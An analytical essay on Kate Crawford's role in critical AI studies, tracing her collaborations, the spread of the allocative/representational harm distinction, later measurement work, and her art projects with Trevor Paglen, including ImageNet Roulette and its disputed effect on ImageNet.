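# Kate Crawford's influence on critical AI studies and her collaborations with artists

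## Kate Crawford, her collaborators and the field of critical AI studies

Kate Crawford studies the social and political side of artificial intelligence. Her best-known book, *Atlas of AI* (2021), describes AI as an industry that runs on minerals, energy, labour and data. She also exhibits as an artist. Much of her work is collaborative, including papers and artworks that other people took up. These credit two, four or seven people, among them computer scientists, lawyers, designers and doctoral students, so her influence is partly due to her collaborators.

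Crawford works in critical AI studies, a field of research, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, that examines AI as a set of techniques, institutions and ideas with a history and a politics. No single person founded the field. It is hard to say how much of it goes back to Crawford, but knowing where she worked and with whom helps.

### Posts and institutions

For much of her career Crawford has held a post at Microsoft Research in New York, where she co-founded FATE, a group that works on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. Some of her later partnerships had begun by 2014. Microsoft's list of her papers shows that she published that year with Jason Schultz, a law professor; Mike Ananny, who studies journalism and algorithms; and Luke Stark and Mary L. Gray, who both became well-known critics of AI.

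In 2017 Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. When Crawford later moved to the University of Southern California, its Annenberg school of communication called AI Now the world's first university institute for research on the social implications of AI. That is true only if read narrowly, since Cambridge had opened its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016.

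Neither founder runs the AI Now Institute today. It has operated independently since mid-2022 and takes no money from corporate donors. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West are its co-executive directors, and October 2026 items on its *Press* page also give them that title. Whittaker remains as chief advisor. Crawford is not listed as a team member, so recent reports from the institute she helped to start offer very little evidence of her own thinking.

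When Crawford became a research professor at USC in March 2021, she was already the first visiting chair of AI and Justice at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Her main research group is now Knowing Machines, a project funded by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Its members study training sets, the collections of examples, often labelled, that machine-learning systems learn from. Crawford leads the group with her old co-authors Ananny and Schultz, and the team includes a data journalist, a podcaster and Vladan Joler, the artist with whom she made *Anatomy of an AI System* and *Calculating Empires*.

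The November 2026 biography on Crawford's website lists the USC professorship, the Paris chair and two appointments for 2026, at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and at Amherst College. The Paris chair is a little less certain than the others, because the website for *Calculating Empires* (Crawford and Joler, 2023) describes it in the past tense. It is also unclear whether she still works at Microsoft. When the Weizenbaum Institute (2026) announced her Berlin stay on 30 July, it still listed her as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research New York. Her November biography mentions Microsoft's laboratory only as the home of FATE, but a short biography can leave out a job, so this does not prove that she has left.

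### What critical AI studies is

The literary scholars Raley and Rhee (2023) give a definition that others have since adopted in *Critical AI*, their introduction to a special issue of the journal *American Literature*. They accept that "AI" is a reductive and even absurd name, but keep it as shorthand for a mixture of technologies and social practices that a scholar can study "as concept, ideology, and dispositif". *Dispositif* is Michel Foucault's term for the whole arrangement of institutions, rules and knowledge through which power works.

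Raley and Rhee think the critic should be able to navigate a code repository, know enough about society and economics to relate AI to new forms of capital, and know enough history to place machine learning in the longer story of cybernetics, probability and computer graphics. They want her to work close to the systems, in a lab, an archive or a classroom, and to explain them as well as criticise them. This is one reason artists are so prominent in the field. Raley and Rhee open with Anna Ridler, who photographed thousands of tulips over three months, labelled them by hand and exhibited the training set as an artwork.

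The definition also excludes some research on AI. Leonard (2024), in *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape*, a survey of projects in the United States, adopts it and leaves out the AI institutes funded by the National Science Foundation, on the ground that researchers there ask how AI can serve society but rarely whether it should. Leonard disagrees with Raley and Rhee about the word "AI", expecting the shorthand to lose its usefulness and advising scholars to write "transformer-based language models" instead. Leonard also observes that scholars in the field stake their credibility on the thesis that AI is less revolutionary than its promoters claim, yet rely on public excitement about AI to bring in grants. That thesis has become harder to defend since 2024.

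Raley and Rhee's essay cites three of Crawford's works, six times in all. It cites *Excavating AI*, which she wrote with the artist Trevor Paglen, once, on the assumptions built into ImageNet, a labelled database of over 14 million images that engineers widely used to train and test image recognition. It cites *Anatomy of an AI System* twice, as an example of research that follows a single company or device and as an example of explaining machine learning through pictures. It cites *Atlas of AI* three times: on extractive industry and labour, on "AI" as a phrase onto which people project hopes and fears, and in a closing list of five lines of inquiry for the humanities. The last citation is the most important because, under epistemology, the study of what counts as knowledge, Raley and Rhee write that her picture of AI as a "Linnaean order of machine-readable tables" sums up the whole theme.

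Other scholars have also written about most of these topics. Tung-Hui Hu's *A Prehistory of the Cloud* (2015) covers infrastructure, and Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019) covers labour. Raley and Rhee treat correlation and pattern recognition as a central theme, for which they rely on Louise Amoore, Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, Luciana Parisi and Hito Steyerl. On discrimination, another central theme, they cite Cathy O'Neil, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, Virginia Eubanks, Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin. They do not cite Crawford there, even though her 2017 keynote on representational harm (harm done when a system portrays a social group in a way that lowers its standing) dealt with that subject. Critical work on AI also began before any of these books. Alison Adam, who had worked as a software developer on a research project about British social security law, published a feminist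 critique of AI in 1998.

Raley and Rhee also printed short statements from six researchers whose work they call central to their own thinking: Caroline Bassett, David M. Berry, M. Beatrice Fazi, Orit Halpern, Colin Milburn and Luciana Parisi. Crawford is not among them. I would be wary of reading much into her absence, because editors of a literary journal naturally turn to theorists of literature, media and philosophy, and people decline invitations. Still, a newcomer who learned the field from this essay would find Crawford cited often, alongside dozens of others, and would not take her for the field's founder.

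### Three co-authored works that others took up

In 2012 Crawford and danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft, published "Critical Questions for Big Data", a response to enthusiasts who promised that very large datasets would change how people know things. In it they defended six claims, which they called provocations. One was that bigger data are not always better data, since enlarging a sample of Twitter users does not make it represent people who don't use Twitter. Another was that limited access to big data creates new divides, because the companies that hold the data decide who may study it.

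More than a decade later, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) adopted the same structure in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, first posted in 2025. They explicitly acknowledge borrowing it from boyd and Crawford, and they credit the earlier paper with a "transformative impact". Two of their eight provocations closely resemble the originals. "Bigger models are not always better models" replaces "data" with "models", and "Limited access to compute enables corporate capture" shifts the concern about access from data to computing power. Others owe little to the 2012 paper. The claim that models make words while people make meaning, for example, draws on literary theory, particularly Roland Barthes's argument that a text gets its meaning from its readers. Klein and colleagues also end each provocation with advice to AI researchers, such as asking whether a small model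 would do the job.

The later paper took its format and a couple of theses from the earlier one, with full acknowledgement, but this was influence between like-minded people. Klein and colleagues complain that researchers outside the humanities rarely read or cite humanities work on AI, and they wrote for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing because they hoped to change that.

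"Datasheets for Datasets" started nearer to engineering. Timnit Gebru, then a postdoctoral researcher in the FATE group, led it, and Crawford was the last of seven authors. They circulated it in 2018 and published it in a journal in 2021. Their model was the electronics industry, where a manufacturer supplies each component with a sheet that gives its operating limits and test results. Training sets usually came with nothing of the kind. A datasheet is a structured document in which the makers of a dataset answer questions under seven headings:

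- **Motivation:** why they made the dataset, and who paid for it.
- **Composition:** what it contains, what is missing, and whether anyone could identify individuals from it.
- **Collection:** how they gathered the data, and whether the people in it knew and consented.
- **Preprocessing:** how they cleaned and labelled it.
- **Uses:** what others have done with it, and what nobody should do with it.
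- **Distribution:** who may have it, and on what terms.
- **Maintenance:** who will correct errors and answer questions later.

Gebru and her co-authors wanted the process of writing a datasheet to make people think about choices they might otherwise overlook, so they advised against automating it. A datasheet is limited by its makers' knowledge and candour, and a team that has scraped billions of items from the web may not know what its dataset contains.

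The term "datasheet" has since entered European law. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out the technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. Where relevant, providers must give their data requirements "in terms of datasheets" that describe the training sets, including their provenance and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected the data, and the procedures for labelling and cleaning it. These requirements closely resemble the middle of the 2018 list. The Act doesn't cite any papers, but statutes seldom do. Since "datasheet" was an ordinary engineering word long before Gebru and her colleagues adopted it, the similar contents are better evidence of their influence than the shared term.

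Also in 2018, Dillon Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker wrote AI Now's framework for algorithmic impact assessment, for public agencies that buy or build automated decision systems, such as software that helps to allocate benefits or score defendants. They took the idea from environmental and privacy law, where an authority has to study the likely effects of a project before going ahead. Their version has five parts. The agency assesses the system for bias and effects on fairness. It arranges for outside researchers to examine the system over time. It tells the public which systems it has or plans to acquire, and publishes its assessment before the purchase, so that the public hears about a system while the agency can still decide against it. It invites comments and answers questions. Finally, the government gives people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harm that the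 agency has failed to correct.

In 2019 Canada's federal government introduced a tool with the same name. Officials who want to automate a decision fill in a questionnaire, and the score assigns the system to one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as expert review or a final decision by a human. The tool's name and date are consistent with AI Now's influence, but its procedure is less so, because it relies on the department's own answers and has no equivalent of AI Now's round of public comment. Canada also had its own precedent in the privacy impact assessments that federal departments had been carrying out since 2002. A link to the AI Now framework is plausible, but the shared name is not enough to establish it.

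### Students and junior colleagues

Will Orr, Edward Kang, Hamsini Sridharan and Frances Corry, all younger researchers, appear repeatedly in the work of Knowing Machines. Orr's doctoral adviser is Mike Ananny, not Crawford, according to USC Annenberg's *Will Orr* page. Crawford has been Orr's project leader and co-author. *Will Orr CV* lists a research assistantship at Knowing Machines from 2022, an internship with Microsoft's FATE group in the same year and two 2024 articles with Crawford.

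The other three have or are working towards doctorates from USC's Annenberg School. Kang belonged to Knowing Machines while he was there, according to NYU Steinhardt's *Edward B. Kang* profile, and studies voice recognition and the limits of machine learning. USC Annenberg's *Hamsini Sridharan* page describes a doctoral candidate who works on digital technology and ideas about the environment. Corry took up a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania, with a post at Pittsburgh to follow in 2023. A project's leader does not necessarily supervise its members, so "junior colleague" is the safer description for all three. Crawford and Joler also credit all four as research advisors on *Calculating Empires*.

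Their joint publications are mostly about how people make and maintain datasets. *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) draws on interviews with people who build training sets (18 people, according to Knowing Machines' *Publications* page) and found their work "messy and contingent". Machine learning engineers call the labels in a dataset "ground truth" and mark a system right or wrong against them. If the labels depend on the circumstances in which a particular team worked, a high score shows agreement with that team's choices. Eighteen interviews cannot show how common any one problem is, but they are direct testimony from people whom researchers had seldom asked. In a second paper, Orr and Crawford used the interviews to make seven recommendations for dataset makers.

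In 2022, Corry and Sridharan published a framework for withdrawing datasets with Ananny, Schultz, Crawford and the paper's first author, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. An earlier version, on the publication list of Knowing Machines, used the term "zombie datasets" for datasets that people keep using after their makers have retracted them. The framework standardises how makers document and announce a withdrawal, which extends the thinking behind datasheets to the end of a dataset's life. Some of the group's research does not involve Crawford. In a 2024 paper, for example, Orr and Kang treat benchmarking, the practice of ranking AI systems on shared tests, as a competitive sport.

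### Telling influence from resemblance

Crawford has many co-authors, and many other scholars work on related subjects, so similarity to her work is weak evidence of her influence. Judging that influence requires distinguishing three cases.

The simplest kind of influence is credited use, where a writer takes up an idea and names Crawford's work as the source. Some writers rely on the source much more than others. Klein and colleagues credited the 2012 provocations and built a whole paper on their structure, whereas a surname in a string of citations may show only that the writer knows the cited work exists. Credit for joint work also belongs to every co-author. A team that fills in a datasheet and cites the paper is following Gebru at least as much as Crawford.

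Lawmakers and companies routinely use research without crediting it, since they have little reason to cite sources. Evidence of influence then has to come from distinctive wording, a matching list of items, or a record of who advised the drafters. Annex IV is a plausible example because its list is so similar to that of Gebru and her co-authors, although a note from someone who drafted it would be stronger evidence than any comparison of texts.

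Finally, people reach similar ideas independently. Hu published a study of the cloud in 2015, three years before *Anatomy of an AI System* and six before *Atlas of AI*, so it could not have drawn on either. A scholar who writes about cables and data centres today may have learned to do so from Hu, from Crawford, from both, or from a newspaper report about a local data centre. Publishing after Crawford does not show that the scholar was influenced by her.

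## Representational harm: the concept and its spread

Before 2017, computer scientists who worked on discrimination mostly studied decisions about loans, jobs and bail. Solon Barocas, Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach reviewed this research and concluded that it missed a whole range of harms. In their terms, an allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds an opportunity or resource from members of a group. A representational harm lies in how the system portrays the group, and can occur even when nobody loses a resource. The two terms have spread widely and are often credited to Crawford alone.

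### The 2017 paper and the keynote

The four presented the distinction in 2017 at SIGCIS, a conference for historians of computing. Crawford's publication list names them alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who thought of what. That December she presented the idea at NIPS, the largest machine learning conference, in a keynote called *The Trouble with Bias* (2017). According to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*, the conference drew nearly 8,000 researchers and her talk had no equations. In a February 2018 interview with Microsoft Research, she described the work as joint research with the other three.

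Later papers do not all credit the same source for the distinction. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) takes it from the four-author paper, while *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) credits only Crawford's talk.

Crawford spent much of the talk on the word "bias". In statistics it means a systematic error, such as a sample that differs from the population, while in law it means prejudging a case. A system can be free of statistical bias and still produce bias in the legal sense, so engineers and lawyers who discussed bias often misunderstood each other. According to notes by the technical publisher Packt, Crawford proposed treating bias as a skew that produces a type of harm, and then asked which type.

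Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes Crawford's definitions of allocative and representational harm. A system does allocative harm, she said, when it "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Taken literally, this covers every mortgage decision a bank's software makes, so the definition needs the word "unfairly". A system does representational harm when it helps to keep some groups subordinate "along the lines of identity". Allocation happens at a particular moment, and an auditor can count the refusals and compare groups. Representational harm is much harder to formalise because it works slowly, through attitudes and beliefs, and there is no single transaction to count.

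Crawford listed five kinds of representational harm:

- Stereotyping. Google Translate assigned genders to Turkish pronouns, which have none. Researchers had also found in 2016 that word embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers so that related words sit close together, placed some occupations nearer to "he" and others nearer to "she".
- Recognition, where a system fails to see a group properly. Nikon's camera software took Asian faces to be blinking.
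- Denigration, or the use of offensive labels. Her example was the list of suggestions that a search engine offered to people who typed "jews should".
- Under-representation. An image search for "CEO" returned a page of mostly white men, with one woman at the very bottom. In the Microsoft interview she added that the first woman was quite often CEO Barbie.
- Ex-nomination, a term from Roland Barthes, where a dominant group goes unnamed because everyone treats it as the norm. A system with the labels "doctor" and "female doctor", but no "male doctor", would be an example.

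The kinds of representational harm overlap, since the CEO search is also an example of stereotyping. Crawford then discussed the usual fixes, such as blocking offensive terms and "scrubbing to neutral", and asked whose idea of neutrality the engineers were using. She also argued that classification is always a product of its time, a theme she and Paglen took up two years later in *ImageNet Roulette*.

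Both the examples and the two-way split had precedents. Latanya Sweeney and Safiya Noble had each published studies of demeaning search results in 2013, and political philosophers had argued since the 1990s that injustice concerns people's social status as well as their share of resources. Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach gave the two kinds of harm names that engineers could use, and the contrast between them explained why existing audits missed representational harm.

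### Three hard cases

Google Photos once tagged Black people as "gorillas". Nobody lost a job or a loan, so an audit of decisions would have missed the harm. The error alone doesn't explain the harm either, because tagging a person as a lamp-post would be just as inaccurate but would demean nobody. Katzman, Wang and colleagues point out in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) that the tag and the picture are each unobjectionable alone. The pairing is harmful because racists have long likened Black people to gorillas. Crawford's definition fits the case well, but only someone who knows that history could apply it.

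A female doctor tagged "nurse" is a less clear case, because "nurse" is not an insult and one wrong tag may be an accident. Katzman and colleagues hold that representational harms are harms to groups, affecting the standing of all their members. On this view, a single mistagged doctor may have a grievance, but the representational harm is that the system keeps tagging female doctors as nurses, perhaps because it has learned to associate long hair with nursing. An investigator therefore needs many pictures to show this harm, whereas one "gorilla" tag is enough for a complaint.

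The most difficult case is an image search with accurate results. Noble found that searches for "doctor" returned mostly men and searches for "nurse" mostly women, which roughly matched the makeup of the two professions in the United States. Crawford's definition doesn't mention accuracy, so accurate results count as harmful if they reinforce subordination. Whether they do depends partly on how viewers respond. Kay, Matuszek and Munson found in 2015 that changing the mix of men and women in image results shifted people's estimates of the real mix, which is some evidence that such results matter. Still, showing equal numbers of men and women would mislead a student who wanted to see how unequal medicine is. The definition identifies a possible harm here but doesn't settle which results the search engine should show.

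### Does representational harm lie at the root of allocative harm?

According to Packt's notes, Crawford also made a stronger claim, that representational harm is at the root of all forms of allocative harm. Her main example came from Sweeney, who found that searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. An employer who looks up an applicant may see such an advertisement and choose someone else, in which case the portrayal has led to the loss of a job. Sweeney argued that this could happen but did not show that it had.

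Abbasi and colleagues provided a mathematical version of the link. They treat each person as a point whose coordinates are the features in a dataset. Stereotyping pulls every member of a minority group towards one typical member, the exemplar *c*, and leaves the majority where it is. A person at point *p* moves to

*p*′ = (1 − α)*p* + α*c*

where α measures the strength of the stereotype. At α = 0 nothing moves, and at α = 1 everyone in the group looks identical to the exemplar. Suppose the exemplar scores 90 in mathematics and another member scores 50. With α at 0.5, the dataset records the second person as a 70. The pull can also affect some features and leave others alone, so that a stereotype about mathematics need not alter what the data show about sport.

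In their other model, which they took from the economist Pedro Bordalo and co-authors, people notice traits that distinguish a group, even rare ones, and exaggerate how common they are. The model divides a trait's frequency inside the group by its frequency outside, raises the result to a power ρ, multiplies that by the trait's true frequency in the group, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If 10% of a group has a trait, compared with 5% of everyone else, and ρ is 2, observers will believe that about 33% of the group has it.

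Abbasi and colleagues then traced what happens when a system learns from such data. In linear regression, the standard method for predicting a number from several features, the fitted weights change partly in proportion to α and partly with its square. Stereotyped data also distort a simple classifier and a method for sorting people into clusters. To repair the data, they assumed that the two groups are really alike and used the majority to estimate where the minority's points had been before the pull. The repair worked on synthetic datasets, but it depends heavily on that assumption, which they admit is false for some traits, such as height, which differs on average between women and men.

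This evidence supports less of Crawford's claim than it seems to. Abbasi and colleagues use "representation" to mean a row of data inside a system, whereas Crawford was mostly talking about portrayals that people see. Their result shows that distorted data can lead to unequal decisions, but it isn't evidence that insulting search results lead to people being denied loans.

The word "all" is also hard to defend. A lender that insists on a long credit history will turn away recent immigrants even if nobody thinks badly of them. Causation can also run the other way, since an accurate search engine will show few women in senior hospital jobs if hospitals promote few women. Representational harm probably contributes to many allocative harms, which would be reason enough to study it, and Crawford defines it as a harm even where it contributes to none.

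### Measuring it

By the early 2020s engineers had many tests for "bias" in image tagging, the task of attaching descriptive words to pictures, but they rarely explained what harm a test was meant to catch. Katzman and colleagues, a team that included Barocas and Wallach, sorted the tests into five approaches. All five can reveal stereotyping:

| Approach | What the researcher checks | A sign of stereotyping |
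|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Whether a tag or pairing on a list of harmful ones ever appears | The system uses the tags "boyish" and "girly" |
| Distribution | How often different groups get each tag | Men get tags about jobs, women get tags about looks |
| Performance | Whether the tags are equally accurate for each group | "Doctor" is more accurate for men |
| Perturbation | Whether changing one aspect of a picture changes its tags | Similar portraits of male and female CEOs get different tags |
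| Internals | What the system relies on inside | The system focuses on a truck when it wrongly tags a woman as a man |

They also distinguished four harms: stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and reifying, which means treating a social category as natural and fixed when its boundaries are open to dispute. The list is recognisably a revision of Crawford's. Denigration became demeaning, recognition and under-representation fall mostly under erasing, ex-nomination is no longer a separate category, and reifying is new.

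Katzman and colleagues gave an example of each approach measuring each harm, for twenty combinations. Because the same approach can measure different harms, an engineer who reports that tags differ between men and women has not yet explained what is wrong with the difference, and two teams using the same test may be worried about different harms.

Repairing one harm can also cause another. The simplest way to stop a system reifying gender is to delete its gender tags, but deleting a group's tags is also a way of erasing the group. Engineers could avoid stereotypes by distributing tags equally between Black and white football players, but doing so would hide how race affects the players' lives. When Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities. Katzman and colleagues suggest considering what the system is for. A social media company might delete a risky tag, while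 developers who write picture descriptions for blind users might decide that leaving people out is worse than an occasional wrong word.

These papers come from an earlier period, when the typical worry was a classifier with a fixed list of labels. A model that generates text and images can portray any group in any setting, so nobody can list its harmful outputs in advance.

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) put the vocabulary into a broader scheme after reviewing 172 papers and frameworks. They credit the 2017 work to all four of its authors, adopt the subtypes that Katzman and colleagues had developed for image tagging, and describe the two original terms as conceptually dominant in machine learning since 2017. That judgement is a little circular, because they used "allocative harm" and "representational harm" as search terms. They place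 quality-of-service harm alongside these two, where a system works worse for some groups than for others, as when speech recognition is less accurate for certain accents. They trace this term to a paper by Sarah Bird and colleagues, which Wallach also co-authored.

In *Measuring What Matters*, published in October 2025, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 papers and assigned each a main type of harm. They found 198 for allocative harm, 104 for representational harm and 53 for quality-of-service harm. This fits Crawford's view that representation is harder to formalise, but the numbers are rough. The same comparison of error rates can be used for any of the three types, so the team classified it by how each paper framed it. Their database search also stopped at August 2023, so they missed most of the work on generative models.

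Rismani and colleagues found that none of the 104 measures of representational harm covered the interaction between users and outputs. In the whole collection, they found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. Crawford's definition concerns what systems do to a group's place in society, but the tests measure properties of data, models and outputs, and researchers have mostly assumed that these properties lead to such harm.

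### From research papers to company documents

Microsoft published its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules for product teams, in 2022. Its three fairness goals cover quality of service, the allocation of resources and opportunities, and a requirement that teams minimise "stereotyping, demeaning, and erasing outputs". The Standard is a rulebook and doesn't cite the 2017 paper, but it is easy to see how the paper's ideas could have reached it. Crawford told Microsoft Research in 2018 that product groups were already bringing questions about discriminatory outputs to her and Wallach, and several of Katzman's co-authors, who used the same three words, worked at the company. Evidence for uncredited use is rarely stronger than this, but it suggests the influence of a group of colleagues rather than Crawford alone, and Wallach and Barocas did more than she did to develop the categories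 after 2017.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the safety document it published with the model in March 2023, has a section called "Harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service". In it, OpenAI reported that the model could reproduce stereotyped and demeaning associations about marginalised groups. The 2017 distinction had only two terms, so the heading comes from the later three-part vocabulary, perhaps through Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner at the time.

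"Representational harm" did not become a standard heading. The 2025 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both report scores on BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a text leaves the answer open. BBQ measures stereotyping, one of Crawford's five kinds of representational harm, under the older name of bias. Its scores don't measure whether a model erases a group or treats another as the norm.

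Researchers still use the terms. In *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used them to code 91 research papers and 28 public texts, such as news articles and policy briefs. They credit the scheme to Shelby and colleagues, so readers have to follow another citation to trace "representational harm" to Crawford and her co-authors. Smith and colleagues also found that the research papers tended to trace harms no further than the dataset, while the public texts traced them to history and institutions. Crawford had made much the same complaint about technical fixes in her keynote, before her work moved from bias to power.

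### The misrecognition objection

Some philosophers accept that these harms exist but doubt that "representation" is the right name for them. Edenberg and Wood, in *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness*, look for the root causes in epistemic injustice, the wrong of discounting people as sources of knowledge. Engelmann and Susser (2026), by contrast, argue in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* that researchers have already relied too much on questions of knowledge.

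Their target is a common procedure in work on generative AI. Researchers survey a group about its values or customs, train a model to reproduce the answers, and score it on how closely it does so. The aim is accuracy. Engelmann and Susser think this is the wrong test, for the following reasons:

1. To judge whether a portrayal is accurate, one needs something stable to compare it with. Most social groups have no fixed boundaries, and their members disagree about what defines them and change their minds.
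2. When members disagree about a portrayal, somebody has to decide whose view counts, and nobody has clear authority to do so. Inviting the community to take part helps, but the company usually still chooses the participants, the questions and whether the answers change anything. Common training methods then average people's judgements into a single score, which hides the disagreement.
3. Even a portrayal that everyone agrees is accurate can keep a group in a subordinate position. Their example is Noble's doctors and nurses.

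A developer could therefore maximise accuracy without reducing the injustice. The last premise matters most, since it would be enough by itself to support this conclusion. The first is persuasive about a culture's values or symbols but much less so about plain facts, such as the share of doctors who are women, which one can look up. Engelmann and Susser would keep accuracy as a warning sign for cases that need a closer look.

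They replace it with just recognition, based on the political philosopher Nancy Fraser's idea of parity of participation. For Fraser, a society is just when its arrangements let all adults deal with one another as peers. This requires that everyone have enough resources and that institutional norms not systematically devalue some kinds of people. They would therefore judge an output by whether it helps or hinders people in taking part as equals. The test applies within groups as well as between them, so a religious minority could not demand a flattering portrayal of practices that subordinate its own women.

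This view keeps most of Crawford's 2017 idea. Fraser's two requirements correspond closely to allocative and representational harm, and Engelmann and Susser still count stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as ways of lowering a group's status. Crawford had already defined representational harm by subordination, so their objection applies more to the later accuracy tests than to her definition. The view does conflict with her claim that representational harm is at the root of allocative harm, because Fraser holds that neither kind of injustice reduces to the other. Engelmann and Susser give the example of a company that relocates production for profit. Its workers lose their jobs even though nobody respects their labour less than before.

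The new standard is harder to use than the one it replaces. Engelmann and Susser acknowledge that no metric can calculate it and that people must settle cases by public argument. But somebody has to decide who joins that argument and when it ends, which raises the same problem of authority that they raised against accuracy. They also concede that deliberately unrealistic pictures could make users trust a model less. Their work would help a company that has to choose this week between a realistic page of doctors and a balanced one see what to argue about, but it wouldn't settle the choice.

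## Art as research: the works with Trevor Paglen and Vladan Joler

Crawford's 2017 keynote was mostly about what finished AI systems show people. Over the next two years, she and Trevor Paglen, an American artist known for his work on surveillance, studied the pictures used to train such systems. They presented the results in September 2019 as an essay, a web application and an exhibition in Milan.

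### The argument of Excavating AI

In *Excavating AI* (2019), Crawford and Paglen divide a training set into three layers and argue that its makers judge people at every layer. The top layer is the taxonomy, the arrangement of all the categories. ImageNet's makers took theirs from WordNet, a database of English words begun at Princeton in the 1980s, and so inherited a scheme that filed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual" and "bisexual" under "sensualist".

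The next layer is the individual category. A photograph can show an apple, but many nouns for people express judgements about them. ImageNet's 2,800 or so categories of person included "failure", "hypocrite" and "loser" alongside "trumpeter" and "tennis player". The bottom layer is the single labelled picture. A child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled "snob".

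All three layers rest on the assumption that members of a category share something visible, which software can find by comparing enough photographs. ImageNet had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, although the two ranks don't differ in appearance. Crawford and Paglen compare this approach to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from people's features. They conclude that deleting offensive labels or balancing skin tones can't repair a training set, because somebody still has to decide what a picture of a person means.

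The argument is very convincing for "debtor" but much less so for "scuba diver", because a mask and an air tank are good evidence for the label. Crawford and Paglen hold that every layer of every training set is political, but this claim doesn't help an engineer decide which categories to keep.

### ImageNet Roulette and Training Humans

The web application, *ImageNet Roulette*, let people try the "person" categories on themselves. It worked as follows:

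1. Leif Ryge, a developer at Paglen's studio, trained an image classifier on ImageNet's pictures of people and their labels, leaving out proper nouns.
2. A visitor to the website uploaded a photograph.
3. A face detector looked for faces and passed any it found to the classifier.
4. The classifier picked a label from its list, going by the patterns it had learned from ImageNet.
5. The website returned the photograph with a box around the face and the label attached. If the detector found no face, the classifier labelled the whole scene.

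The list had 2,395 categories, according to *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* (Barber, 2019) in Wired. The app labelled Barber a "psycholinguist" and a nobody. *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images after art project* (Ruiz, 2019), in the Art Newspaper, reproduces a post by a Black user who got only racial labels, whatever picture they uploaded.

Crawford and Paglen openly said they had arranged for such results. They had trained the model on the "person" categories alone, which engineers seldom did, and they described the offensive labels as "by design". *ImageNet Roulette* therefore showed what would happen if somebody built a system on those labels, but it wasn't evidence that anybody else had built one.

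Credit for the application is also uneven. Press reports named both Crawford and Paglen, but on the *ImageNet Roulette* page of his studio's website, Paglen calls it "my project" and the essay a joint work. Art in America (2026) notes that two chapters of his new book, *How to See Like a Machine*, refer back to the application.

The exhibition *Training Humans* ran at the Fondazione Prada's Osservatorio from September 2019 to February 2020. Crawford and Paglen hung training images from the 1960s onwards on the walls as photographs. In *Training Humans*, Paglen calls them a kind of vernacular photography, the term for everyday pictures not made as art. One set was FERET, a collection of faces from 1993 to 1996 that a US military counterdrug programme funded, according to AnOther's *Training Humans at Fondazione Prada*. Crawford and Paglen also showed two sets from 2015 whose subjects had not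 agreed to appear in a dataset: 46,836 selfies that researchers in Florida had scraped from Instagram, and footage from a webcam in a San Francisco café.

### Did the artwork change ImageNet?

On 17 September 2019, five days after the exhibition opened, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove about 600,000 images of people. Many accounts attribute this to *ImageNet Roulette*. *Trevor Paglen*, the Time Sensitive podcast's introduction to the artist, describes the work as "leading" ImageNet to remove half a million images.

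The dates don't support the claim that *ImageNet Roulette* prompted the changes to ImageNet. Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including ImageNet's co-creators Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng, began the project described in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) on 1 September 2018. They disabled downloads of almost the whole dataset in January 2019 and sent a paper to reviewers that August, all before *ImageNet Roulette* went viral. Crawford and Paglen's own essay has a section about the pictures that vanished in January.

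The artists may have affected the timing of the announcement. Yang and colleagues published their summary while the paper was still under review, in the same week that Twitter users were posting their labels, and they took care to say that they had done the work "solely" by themselves. The artists may also have influenced the team through private conversation, since *Excavating AI* thanks Olga Russakovsky, one of the paper's authors, but nothing shows that this changed the team's plans. The clearest sign of Crawford's influence on the paper is its citation of "Datasheets for Datasets", which she co-wrote.

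Yang and colleagues sorted the labels in two steps. Twelve graduate students first flagged every label that might be unsafe. They marked 438 as offensive in any context and 1,155 as sensitive, such as those for religion or sexual orientation. Online workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how easily each remaining label brought a picture to mind. "Hobbyist" scored 1.20 and "rock star" 4.86. The team judged any label below 4 to be non-visual and advised engineers not to train on it.

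| Categories of person | Number of categories | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but non-visual | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and visual | 158 | 133,697 |
| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

The ImageNet team later removed more of the categories than it had announced. It now reports that it has removed 2,702 of them from the full dataset, leaving 130.

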